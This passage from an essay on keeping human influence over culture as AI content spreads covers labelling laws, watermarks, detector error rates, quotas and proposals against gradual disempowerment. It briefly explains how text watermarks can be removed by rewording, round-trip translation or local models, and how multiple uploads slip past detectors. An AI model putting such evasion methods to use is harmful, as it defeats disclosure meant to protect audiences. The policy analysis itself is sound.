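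The American rule doesn't seem to have slowed production much. Machine-made uploads to Deezer grew about ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026. A streaming service can still pay for plays of a song that nobody owns, and a café can copy it for free, which may help it spread. The rule also gives applicants a reason to hide their use of AI, which the Copyright Office relies on them to disclose.

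Hollywood's writers got firmer protection by bargaining. The contract that ended their 148-day strike in 2023 bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. It covered all the major studios, so accepting it put none of them at a competitive disadvantage to the others. But it doesn't apply to people who make films with AI at home and post them online.

Archives preserve older variants of culture. In 2020 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stored a copy of its public projects on film in an Arctic mine, which also saved a record of how people programmed before chatbots. Robyn Speer, who maintained a database of how often people use each word in dozens of languages, stopped updating it in 2024, partly because machine text had made the web a poor guide to human writing. Her older figures are still useful, and developers could use such collections to keep models'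 output from becoming less varied, but archives don't give influence to people writing today.

### What European labels cover

Audiences can't favour human work if they don't know which work is human. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required some disclosure under Article 50 of its AI Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave companies whose generators were already on the market a grace period to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December 2026 (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

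Under EU rules, companies that provide AI generators must put a machine-readable mark in the text, pictures, audio and video their systems produce. Companies that publish this content have to label only some of it. They must add a visible label to deepfakes, which falsely appear to show real people, places or events (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, including science and culture, unless a person has properly reviewed it. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

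Most machine-made entertainment falls outside the second duty. A love song by an invented singer would normally need only a mark that listeners can't hear, and the streaming service wouldn't have to tell them the song was machine-made. According to Covington's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, platforms that only distribute other people's AI content don't count as deployers, the law's term for those who use an AI system professionally. The Commission only encourages these platforms to preserve the marks.

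The exception for reviewed text may do more to preserve human influence than the labels do. A magazine can avoid labelling its AI-written articles if an editor takes responsibility for them, though Hamit notes that checking the spelling isn't enough. Publishers who fear that a label would put readers off therefore have a reason to keep editors, but also to exaggerate how much editing took place.

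The marks used to identify AI-made content vary in strength. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how they work. Some files carry a signed record of their origin. A picture can also hold a pattern in its pixels that survives cropping, compression and screenshots. For text, the generator uses a secret key to favour certain words among near-synonyms, and a program with the key can later detect those choices. Someone can remove the text mark by rewording the sentences, translating them into another language and back, or running them through a model on a home computer. Text marks therefore mostly help detect chatbot answers that people copy unchanged.

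The voluntary code that explains how to comply with the law had 266 signatories by 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July (European Commission, 2026). The published list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not the music generators Suno and Udio. The law still binds companies that don't sign, and it applies to firms outside the EU whose output people use there. It's too early to tell whether the law has changed what anyone reads or hears.

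China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further in requiring visible labels on many kinds of AI content, as well as hidden ones in the file, and in requiring platforms to check for the hidden label. A platform must warn users when it finds that label, when the uploader declares that they used AI, or when it detects other signs of AI. If platforms comply, Chinese listeners are therefore more likely than European ones to learn that a song came from a machine. These rules also have a gap, because a provider can supply a file without the visible label to a user who accepts responsibility for adding it.

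Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* lists South Korea, India and some American states among other places developing or enforcing rules. Platforms have also acted on their own. Hamit reports that TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, and that Google has warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

Even a perfect label would say only who made something. Targeting accuracy also depends on telling good machine work from bad.

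### A thousand songs and a good detector

When a song arrives without a mark, a platform has to rely on detection. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new tracks come from machines and 100 from people. A detector catches 95% of the machine tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It misses 45 machine tracks and passes 98 human tracks, so about 31% of the 143 tracks it classifies as human are machine-made.

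The general formula for the machine-made share of the "human" list is:

qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − w))

Here q is the machine share of all tracks, m is the fraction of machine tracks the detector misses, and w is the fraction of human tracks it wrongly flags. If machines make half of all tracks, about 5% of the "human" list is machine-made. If they make 99%, the same detector leaves a list that is about 83% machine-made. So a label that listeners can trust today could become useless as q rises, even if the detector gets no worse.

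A better detector helps a great deal. It would have to catch about 99.4% of machine tracks to keep the machine share of the list below 5% in the first example. Deezer claims to do better, and at its stated error rates less than 2% of the list would be machine-made. But those rates may not hold for tracks from a new generator or from people trying to get past the detector. If each machine track has a 5% chance of slipping through, someone who uploads 20 versions of a song can expect one to reach the "human" list.

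Detection errors can also harm human musicians. Deezer received about 90,000 tracks that it did not class as AI-generated on a busy day in June 2026. If all of those were human, a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human tracks would flag roughly 1,800 of them a day. Those musicians would need a way to appeal, and some might not discover why their songs had stopped reaching listeners.

Human makers could offer evidence that their work is their own. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Writers declare that they wrote the text themselves, so the mark depends mostly on their honesty. A musician could provide stronger evidence by filming a recording session or performing live, but this takes time and favours people who already have equipment and a stage.

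### Bans, limits and filters

Some platforms have changed which works get selected by excluding those made by machines. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned songs made wholly or largely by AI in January 2026 and asked users to report them. That month, the Swedish recording industry kept a song that had topped Spotify's Swedish list out of the national chart because AI had done most of the work. This kept the chart a record of human success, but people had already listened to the song millions of times.

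The record industry wants AI music to be treated more consistently. According to Music Business Worldwide, the trade bodies RIAA and IFPI have proposed that streaming services label tracks as AI-generated or AI-assisted. These labels would match the distinction many listeners draw, but someone would have to decide how much AI help makes a track AI-generated rather than AI-assisted.

In 2023 Amazon limited authors to publishing three new titles a day through its self-publishing service. The limit prevents the most extreme mass publishing without requiring anyone to identify machine text, and it hardly inconveniences human writers. But one account could still publish 1,095 books a year.

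A site can ban machine-written content and still lose users to chatbots. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later estimated that activity on the site fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Programmers could now ask the chatbot instead, and even a perfectly enforced ban couldn't have prevented that.

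A less restrictive option is to let people choose what a recommender shows them. Since 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and TikTok now lets users choose to see less AI content. But such controls can have little effect. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a more open internet, studied more than 20,000 YouTube users and found that pressing "dislike" prevented only about 12% of unwanted recommendations. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel worked better but prevented less than half.

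A chronological feed isn't always better than one ranked by an algorithm. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. People may need a choice between recommenders with different aims, such as one that favours new human musicians, more than they need a way to switch recommendations off.

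### What broadcasting quotas achieved

A quota could guarantee human work a share of what people hear. Canada has required radio stations to play a minimum share of Canadian music since 1971, and France has required 40% of songs on many stations to be in French since 1996. These quotas apply to what stations play, so they guarantee the same share no matter how many foreign songs exist. A quota on a music service's catalogue would be much weaker, because the service could meet it with human songs that it never recommended.

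French stations met their quota for French songs by playing the same few hits again and again, so in 2016 Parliament limited how much a station's ten most-played French songs could count towards it. A quota for human music could fail in the same way, keeping a few famous singers on the air while new ones went unheard. Human culture would then keep its share of attention but become less varied.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as human. Canada's points system judged whether a song was Canadian by who wrote and performed it and where. Much of Bryan Adams's 1991 album *Waking Up the Neighbours* didn't qualify. Adams is Canadian, but he had written the songs with a foreign producer. The regulator later changed the rule. A song with human lyrics, a machine-made melody and a cloned voice would be at least as hard to classify.

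South Korea's experience suggests that quotas alone can't make people watch domestic films. Its cinemas had to show Korean films on up to 146 days a year, but in 1993 Korean films sold only about 16% of tickets. In 2006 the government halved the quota to 73 days. The Korean share fell from 64% that year to 42% in 2008, then rose above half again by 2011. By then Korean studios were making films that people wanted to see. The quota may have helped the industry survive long enough to make them.

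Poor detection would weaken a human quota further. If a station filled a 40% quota by picking at random from the "human" list in the first detector example, only about 27% of its songs would certainly be human. Live performances and chess tournaments that ban engines avoid this problem because people can watch the performers and players.

### The wider proposals

These measures each deal with one market or one kind of work. Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader response that also covers the economy and the state, starting with measuring the problem. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people make, how common and deep relationships between people and AI become, and how well new models can persuade people or invent ideologies.

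Such figures would give early warning, but a music service could measure influence more directly. It could use ratings from a random group of listeners to train its generator, ignore ratings from a similar group, and check whether later songs moved towards the first group's tastes. If they didn't, rating songs would be giving listeners little control.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose limiting AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They also recommend strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for the people they represent.

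Taiwan has tried something like the first of these. In March 2024 its government invited randomly chosen citizens to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of famous people. Several hundred took part in online groups, and software summarised their views. A law on advertising fraud followed within months. That was quick for legislation, but hardly anyone defends fraud, and it would be harder to agree on what a recommender should promote.

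More recent proposals put smaller groups in charge. Civic AI, which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has promoted, would give communities their own modest AI systems that they could inspect, correct and switch off. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has already done part of this. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of speech from Māori speakers in ten days, used the recordings to build speech recognition for their language, and kept control of the data. The approach suits groups that already have shared institutions better than it suits groups without them, such as pop music fans.

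Another idea, from Edelman and colleagues' *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), is for customers to pay an intermediary, which would then pay AI suppliers according to how much they had improved customers' lives. A companion app that made its users lonelier would earn less, however long they spent talking to it. This would help people who can't easily judge the benefits themselves, but suppliers would soon learn to raise whatever score the intermediary used.

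Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their own list, writing that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also say nobody has convincingly described how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept real influence, so it isn't clear what a complete plan would aim for.

### Who bears the cost

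Restrictions on AI often sacrifice something useful, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more a restriction sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. Countries have the same incentive. If a country that restricts AI grows by 2% a year and its neighbour grows by 4%, the neighbour's economy will double relative to the first country's in about 35 years. The most powerful states might then be those whose citizens had the least influence, and the films, software and beliefs of these states would probably spread to everyone else.

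This objection is strong against broad limits on automation but much weaker against most cultural measures. Labelling songs, for example, doesn't slow down factories. Rules about what companies may sell in a market, such as the EU's, also bind foreign companies that sell there, so local firms don't bear the cost alone. Some adopters may even gain. Bandcamp, for instance, can attract listeners who want human music. The cost to adopters becomes serious where the machine-made version is much cheaper and customers don't care who made it. A video game studio that insisted on human-made chairs in its games would make them more expensive without making them more appealing to players.

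### Protection that shuts people in

Protecting a culture gives power to whoever decides what threatens it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if states controlled which cultural expression was acceptable, they would gain unprecedented power over how citizens understood the world, and democratic accountability could suffer. Labelling rules can add to that power. For example, China's hidden labels identify the service that produced a file, which could help investigators trace satirists as well as fraudsters.

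Small communities could misuse protection too. Parents in a strict religious sect who want to keep outside ideas from their children now have to check every book and friendship, and often settle for duller books and poorer job prospects. Machines could write gripping novels with approved morals, teach every subject except the forbidden ones, and read the children's messages. If machines also did most paid work, the sect would give up little income by keeping to itself. And if people lived much longer, its founders might never hand over control to a generation with different views.

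The parents might have good reason to be afraid. The more skilfully machines outside the sect manipulated people, the more sensible it would be to filter what came in. Wise AI advisers might not persuade such communities to stay open, as some people hope, because parents who disliked the advice could choose an adviser that agreed with them.

Courts have faced a milder version of this problem. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade to protect their way of life. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not considered what most of the children wanted. His objection suggests a limit on cultural protection. Adults could filter their own feeds as heavily as they liked, but children would keep some access to teachers, books and people their parents hadn't chosen.

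Labels carry less of this risk than filters, because a person who knows that a machine wrote an argument can still read it. Separation also deprives each community it protects of the new variants that come from borrowing, though it may keep the world as a whole more varied, as mountains can preserve a language. The village that put its stew under a crust, for example, got the idea from a neighbour's pies.
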